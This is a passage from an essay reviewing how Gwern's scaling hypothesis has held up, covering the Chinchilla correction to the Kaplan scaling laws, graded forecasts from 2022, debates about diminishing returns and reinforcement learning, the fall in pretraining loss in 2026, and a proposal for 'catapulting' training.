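In the formula, E is the minimum loss set by the unpredictability of text, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Compute C is about 6ND, so for a fixed C, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is about one half, and ten times the compute should be used to train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

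Hoffmann and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains. Engineers normally lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the adjustments were still large. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the run had been planned to end at that point, which distorted the estimate of how much data helps. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

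The published formula also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and repeated the fit. The original numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20. DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors instead of adding them up. This mistake also made the confidence interval so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis and got 0.50, so the main finding still holds.

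DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The corrected formula makes it possible to calculate where the improvement came from, in nats per token:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Added by limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Added by limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
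| Predicted loss (from unrounded figures) | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The shortage of data raised Gopher's loss far more than its larger size lowered it. Chinchilla's total loss was only about 1% lower, but it did much better on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In 2021, 73 forecasters had on average expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

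This fits Gwern's claim that the last bits matter most, but other differences between the models could also have affected the result. Chinchilla used a better optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare.

The most direct correction to the 2020 picture concerned the cost of larger models. Gwern had thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that compute-optimal training of a one-trillion-parameter model takes 21 trillion tokens and about 400 times GPT-3's compute, which comes to about $2 billion at GPT-3's cost per unit of compute. A ten-trillion-parameter model would need 216 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many as DeepMind had collected for Gopher. Gwern had earlier worried that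 models might need more text than exists to learn the subtler lessons, and these estimates made that a practical concern.

The fitted formula also included an estimate of the minimum loss, which the essay's extrapolations had left out. The estimate, 1.8 nats per token, is more than twice the 0.86 that Gwern had taken as human level, but the numbers are not strictly comparable because OpenAI and DeepMind used different text and tokens.

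Chinchilla's results did not refute the central claim of the scaling hypothesis. Chinchilla improved on Gopher with essentially the same architecture and no newly invented module, and its loss was still predictable from size and data. The strong scaling hypothesis had always involved more data as well as larger networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may save money by training a smaller model for longer, since it will be cheaper to run.

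### The forecasts of May 2022

Two months after the Chinchilla paper, Gwern forecast the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Gwern warned that most of what readers were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years, but not within two. None of the forecasts has a probability attached, and several are worded only as "may" or "perhaps", so the grades below are partly matters of judgement.

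| Forecast of May 2022 | Result by mid-2024 | Position in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023 | Direct access is a standard product | Wrong |
| Video generation will be the next field to fall, though it may take long, and the winner probably won't release its model | OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 but kept the model private | Video generators are on sale | Right |
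| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and record companies sued both | Music generators are on sale | Right, but with no date |
| PaLM will be the largest dense model | Meta's largest Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters | Leading laboratories keep sizes secret | Probably right for leading laboratories |
| Mixture-of-experts models may become genuinely useful | Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 were in use | Common among large open models | Right, but hedged |
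| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples | Not shown | Still unproved in Gwern's note of 2025 | Not fulfilled |
| Leading work on tables of data will start switching to deep learning | Partial, with decision trees still in wide use | Disputed | Too loose to grade |
| A successor to Gato should handle robots, code, chat, forms and games | No such successor appeared | Agents built on language models do much of the computer work | Missed, then partly fulfilled by another route |
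| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Waymo ran driverless taxis in several cities | Waymo has expanded to further cities | Doubtful for 2024, overtaken by 2026 |
| Perhaps automated mathematics is near a sudden advance | AI reached silver-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | AI passed gold-medal standard in July 2025 | Right, but only a "perhaps" |

Gwern later called the forecast about releases "the most important wrong prediction", and excused it by saying that nobody can predict a Sputnik moment. The excuse is only partly convincing, because although nobody could have named the product or the month, Gwern had raised the possibility of such a shock in 2020 and gave it no weight in 2022. In the other half of the forecast, Gwern more accurately predicted that the striking applications would come from start-ups, as ChatGPT, Suno and Udio all did.

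The forecast about dense models followed from Chinchilla, which found that existing models were too large for their training data. Gwern therefore expected money to go into training models of PaLM's size on enough data. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, fits this forecast well. Gwern also expected that few people would be able to explore such models, but Meta let anyone download this one.

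Total parameter counts kept rising through mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Gwern had doubted that this kind of hard routing was the right design, and later concluded that it was the wrong one, because newer models blend many small experts with a dense core. This is partly right, since DeepSeek-V3 has small experts and a shared one, but it still uses hard routing to pick eight of 256 experts for each token.

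The 2022 text said that two blessings of scale would be confirmed. One was robustness to adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. In a 2025 note, Gwern calls this "not yet proven" and says the research was abandoned, partly because the field had turned to small models. The other was continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills. Gwern says that research still strongly supports it but that nobody yet uses it in practice. Both forecasts are untested rather than refuted, but two years passed without the promised confirmation.

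Gwern rates the forecast for tabular data, such as spreadsheets of customers or patients, "Largely true", even if practitioners who use decision trees deny it. But the forecast was about what leading practitioners would use, so their continued preference for trees counts against it.

Gato, a DeepMind model from May 2022, used one network to play video games, chat and control a robot arm. Gwern expected a larger version to make general agents available almost overnight, but hedged about whether it would generalise well. The later verdict is "Unknown", because pressure to compete with ChatGPT ended the research. General agents arrived through language models instead. Gwern had also predicted that no laboratory would offer such an agent through an API, because selling the agents' labour would be more profitable. OpenAI and its rivals now sell API access to agents.

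Gwern was pessimistic about self-driving cars for two reasons: cars could not carry computers big enough for the new models, and established companies were too cautious and too tied to old equipment. Gwern thought a start-up might succeed where they had failed. Events in the first two years gave this pessimism some support. The General Motors subsidiary Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Its own studies have found fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Safety in rare situations remains a problem, as Gwern expected. In May 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after some of its cars had run into gates and chains. The forecast of "no major progress" is nonetheless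 untenable by now, and an established company made the progress.

In the 2022 text, Gwern named mathematics as a possible "who ordered that?" surprise. Gwern suggested that automated theorem proving might be near a phase transition, citing language models that could write code, reasoning in steps, tree search and growing compute. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search for formal proofs, two of the elements Gwern had listed.

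A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof had needed formal notation. Gwern's notes describe ChatGPT as the surprise of the period, but the guess about mathematics has held up better than most others on the list.

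## Reports of a slowdown and the results of 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 several news stories suggested that scaling was no longer producing worthwhile gains. Bloomberg reported that a very large OpenAI model, code-named Orion, had missed the company's targets after a first round of training and had done badly on coding questions unlike those it was trained on. Bloomberg also reported that three leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from very expensive models.

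The economist Scott Sumner quoted the story on the blog Econlib because it fitted his suspicion that language models would gain little from extra data. He reasoned that a person who had fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred.

Gwern replied in the comments that Sumner was right, that nobody in the field would be surprised, and that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start." The power laws that engineers use to plan their models already describe these diminishing returns. According to a one-line entry on Gwern's blog, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a result therefore counts against scaling only if it is worse than the known power laws predict.

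The press reports were too vague for anyone to apply the test. Gwern listed what might have happened to Orion. The training run might have become unstable, or the model might have predicted text less well than forecast. It might have been trained with only ten times GPT-4's compute, too little for a leap like the earlier ones. Or it might have predicted text as well as forecast but not improved on benchmarks, or improved on benchmarks without users noticing.

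OpenAI eventually released the model as GPT-4.5. Its loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.876, against 0.904 for the earlier GPT-4o, so it predicted that code better. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement was as large as the power law implies.

Gwern was more certain that text had not run out. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most training sets, leaves out Twitter, and laboratories had trained on a few million books, while Google Books holds perhaps a few hundred million. Companies with billions of dollars could also license newspaper archives or pay graduate students to write.

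### The price of each step

The philosopher Toby Ord saw the power laws themselves as bad news. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he points out that logarithmic axes make improvement look steady even when it requires very large increases in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, the required compute grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. With the exponent of 0.048 that Gwern used, it takes 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million, times the compute.

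GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but they reduce it for every step alike, so the next step still takes the same multiple of the compute used for the last one.

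Ord's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends heavily on using total loss as the measure. Much of that loss is a floor set by the unpredictability of text, so halving the total may be impossible with any amount of compute. A fairer calculation uses the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute with an exponent of about 0.18. Halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, which is close to the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord also treats the bend in Chinchilla's curve as a sign of even worse scaling, but any curve that approaches a floor has to bend.

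Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, and that the value of the models may rise much faster than the technical measures. A company can keep scaling as long as each model earns enough to pay for the next. Gwern and Ord therefore agree about the scaling curve and differ mainly in how valuable they think further progress along it would be.

### A forecast of disappointment

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

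1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the floor.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have most human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three. The fourth rested on the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nostalgebraist thought that prompting was a poor way to make it. A prompt tests whether a model can do a task and also whether it can guess which task the writer means, and larger models improve at both. BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same benchmarks once researchers had trained it on examples.

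The forecast was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but this would lead to little, and the models would not be smart in any way GPT-2 was not.

nostalgebraist's forecast was right about routine work but wrong about reasoning. Models had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI dates its first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But the forecast was about larger language models, and much of the progress in reasoning came from a different kind of training. nostalgebraist also no longer endorsed every claim in the draft by the time it appeared in November 2021.

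### Gwern's tests for Chinese AI

In the same discussion on Econlib, Sumner asked why advanced chips were so cheap in Chinese wholesale markets. Gwern replied with a deliberately extreme case for pessimism about Chinese AI. He argued that smugglers could bring in plenty of chips, but that these ended up scattered in small lots, while a leading model needs one large, well-integrated data centre. Investors were frightened, founders could lose their homes if a start-up failed, and laboratories preferred copying proven Western products to taking risks. In this scenario, China would catch up with each achievement but always remain "just six months behind".

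Gwern did not entirely believe this. When another commenter was inclined to take it on trust, Gwern offered three questions for checking it instead.

| Date | Question | Answer | Grade for Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Are you reading papers in Mandarin, and where did the result everyone is imitating come from? | The papers were in English, but the result was DeepSeek's R1, from China | Half wrong |
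| November 2025 | Is the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | No, in the United States | Right |
| May 2026 | Do you use a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it is undeniably better? | No | Right |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a serious miss. OpenAI had kept the method behind its reasoning model o1 secret, but DeepSeek worked out a method of its own and published it, and Western researchers then hurried to copy DeepSeek. R1 did come about four months after o1, which fits the picture of Chinese laboratories chasing the leaders.

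Epoch AI lists the successive record holders on its capability index, and every model on the list from March 2025 to March 2026 came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This supports Gwern on the last question. The second and third questions were fairly easy to pass, however, because they are about whether China has overtaken the United States, and the answers would have been the same in a close race.

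### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

R1 and o1 owed their abilities to reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can use more test-time compute on harder questions, much as Jones's Hex players could search longer before a move. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed its score on a mathematics contest rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute and of test-time compute.

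Pretraining loss does not measure this improvement. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much loss and ability can diverge.

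| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a ten-point gain over GPT-4o. o3 gained 22 points with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

The contribution is harder to isolate outside these models. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time that reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more test-time compute all arrived, within a few months of each other. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training had not prepared models for those conditions.

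In a late-2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist suspected that both had gained from reasoning training, and that Anthropic had done so a year later.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly downloadable reasoning models with equal pretraining loss. Newer models were still better than older ones, with performance improving at about half the rate of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75% of that rate). Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for models from the leading private laboratories.

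Some concluded from this that scaling had failed. Goedecke writes in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that by 2024 it was clear to everyone that simply training larger versions of the same model "didn't work", and that the biggest advances since have been reasoning and better reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, took a similar view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, only with bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models still generalise much worse than people.

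OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a different account of the same history in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many newer methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, reinforcement learning works because pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and skills it strengthens.

Both sides are partly right, because Gwern's essay made more than one claim. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 counts against the idea that lowering the prediction loss is the practical route to every ability. But the strong scaling hypothesis was broader and included training on more and harder tasks, a description that fits reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Researchers did not have to build separate modules for planning or correcting mistakes, but they did have to invent a training stage, whose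 early success was in fields where a program can mark the answers.

### How far compute has grown

The next table compares real training runs with the two larger models that Gwern imagined in 2020. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate and includes substantial reinforcement learning.

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 64 |
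| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | below 320 |
| Gwern's thousandfold successor | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 |
| Gwern's human-level model | 6.9 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 million |

The thousandfold step thus took about five years. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Ord takes from Epoch AI, the human-level run would come around the end of 2030, compared with Gwern's date of 2027. If the threefold yearly saving from better algorithms counts as extra compute, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and passed 2.2 million times GPT-3's in about spring 2026. Passing that figure doesn't prove that AI has reached human level, because the figure is based on a guess at the human loss.

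The Claude row comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes him as saying that people overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train, and that even some models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Raw compute is therefore a poor guide to which model is best.

### The fall in loss in 2026

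On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, so that rival laboratories could agree on limits to the pace of development. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) reports that an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

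Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to 13 of the models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow instead. If compute quadruples every year, an exponent of 0.048 reduces the loss by about 6% a year, so the yearly drop shrinks as the loss falls, and shrinks further as the loss nears its floor. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued.

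How much of the fall must better methods explain? A rough answer depends on which earlier trend one extends:

- **The 2020 exponent.** A fall of 0.156 from 0.88 takes about 60 times the effective compute. If actual compute quadruples in a year, better methods must supply the other factor of 15, or about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.
- **OpenAI's pace from 2022 to 2025.** If effective compute was then growing twelvefold a year, each twelvefold increase bought only 0.022. Falling 7.1 times as fast would take 12^7.1, or some 46 million times the effective compute each year, and quadrupling the hardware would account for only 8% of that.

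Measured improvements in method are much slower than either figure requires. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times over six years, or less than a doubling a year. But the paper's largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and private laboratories may know things that the public recipes leave out.

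The second calculation's result is so absurd that the slow years are probably a bad baseline. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements together and use computing capacity it already had.

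The longer trend fits this explanation. With the 2020 exponent, a fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.732 requires about 90 times the effective compute. At twelvefold growth a year, that would take less than two years, and more than three and a half years passed between the two models. By this estimate, no sudden discovery is needed to explain the total improvement, though OpenAI's code may well follow a different exponent from the web text of 2020.

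The numbers may also make the models look better than they are. According to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's objections, laboratories can change the loss by altering how they train or how they format the test. Anthropic's curve also shows a marked drop for an unreleased model of November 2026, which makes an error peculiar to OpenAI less likely. Each company measures on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

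### Gwern's alternative to present-day scaling

Gwern also has doubts about the current way of scaling. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern began in April 2024 and posted on LessWrong in June 2026, proposes a very different kind of training. Gwern rates confidence in the essay's proposal as "unlikely" and its importance as 10.

The essay starts from observations that the scaling hypothesis does not explain. Language models need vastly more text than a child hears, yet learn about as quickly as people in many narrow comparisons. They can memorise a page after one reading and know more facts than any person, but make mistakes that no equally knowledgeable person would make. Tiny changes to an image still fool neural networks. People forget most of their childhood, develop in spurts and have to sleep, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a neural network.

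Even GPT-2 seems "already superhuman" at predicting the next token, as experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues suggest. Yet it was far less capable than people, and further pretraining kept making models more useful. Gwern concludes that something is missing from the simple story of why pretraining works, and suggests that people may predict the important tokens better. This is a substantial concession, because in the 2020 essay Gwern measured the distance to human intelligence by average loss.

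Gwern's explanation is that present models memorise too well. They quickly learn facts and shortcuts that predict the training data, after which training does little to push them towards the underlying rule. The proposal builds on grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of sums and, long after its training error has reached zero, begins to solve new ones.

To get this effect in a language model, Gwern would train a dense network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps over 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of varied, heavily filtered text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a high level and fall. Each rise would throw the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title) so that it could settle into a better one as the rate fell, though the model would appear to be failing for much of the run.

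Gwern suggests a first test on arithmetic that would need less compute. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train small models with both the standard and the new recipe, and compare the slopes of their scaling curves only on those problems. A catapulted model could be worse on average but still outperform the standard one at a large enough scale if its error fell with a steeper exponent. Researchers could then look inside the network to see whether it had learned a real method of addition.

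People learn from thousands to millions of times less data than language models do, and a commenter on LessWrong objected that a bigger network could not close this gap. In the Chinchilla formula, making a model infinitely large removes only the loss caused by its limited size. With the corrected constants, that reduces the data needed to reach the same total loss by a factor of only about seven. The commenter estimated a factor of about ten.

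Gwern replied that the formula describes networks of one design, trained on ordinary text to make the best use of compute, so it gives only a loose lower bound on what other methods could achieve. Training many times on the same text, combining several models and penalizing large parameter values more strongly have already improved data efficiency about tenfold. This is a good answer to the claim that catapulting is impossible, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

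The experiments so far are discouraging. Goedecke points to two. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on very little text, has run for four years without a leap in generalisation, and a model with 9 billion parameters showed no jump on limited data either. Both used networks far smaller than Gwern has in mind. The arithmetic test would be more informative and doesn't need a giant network.
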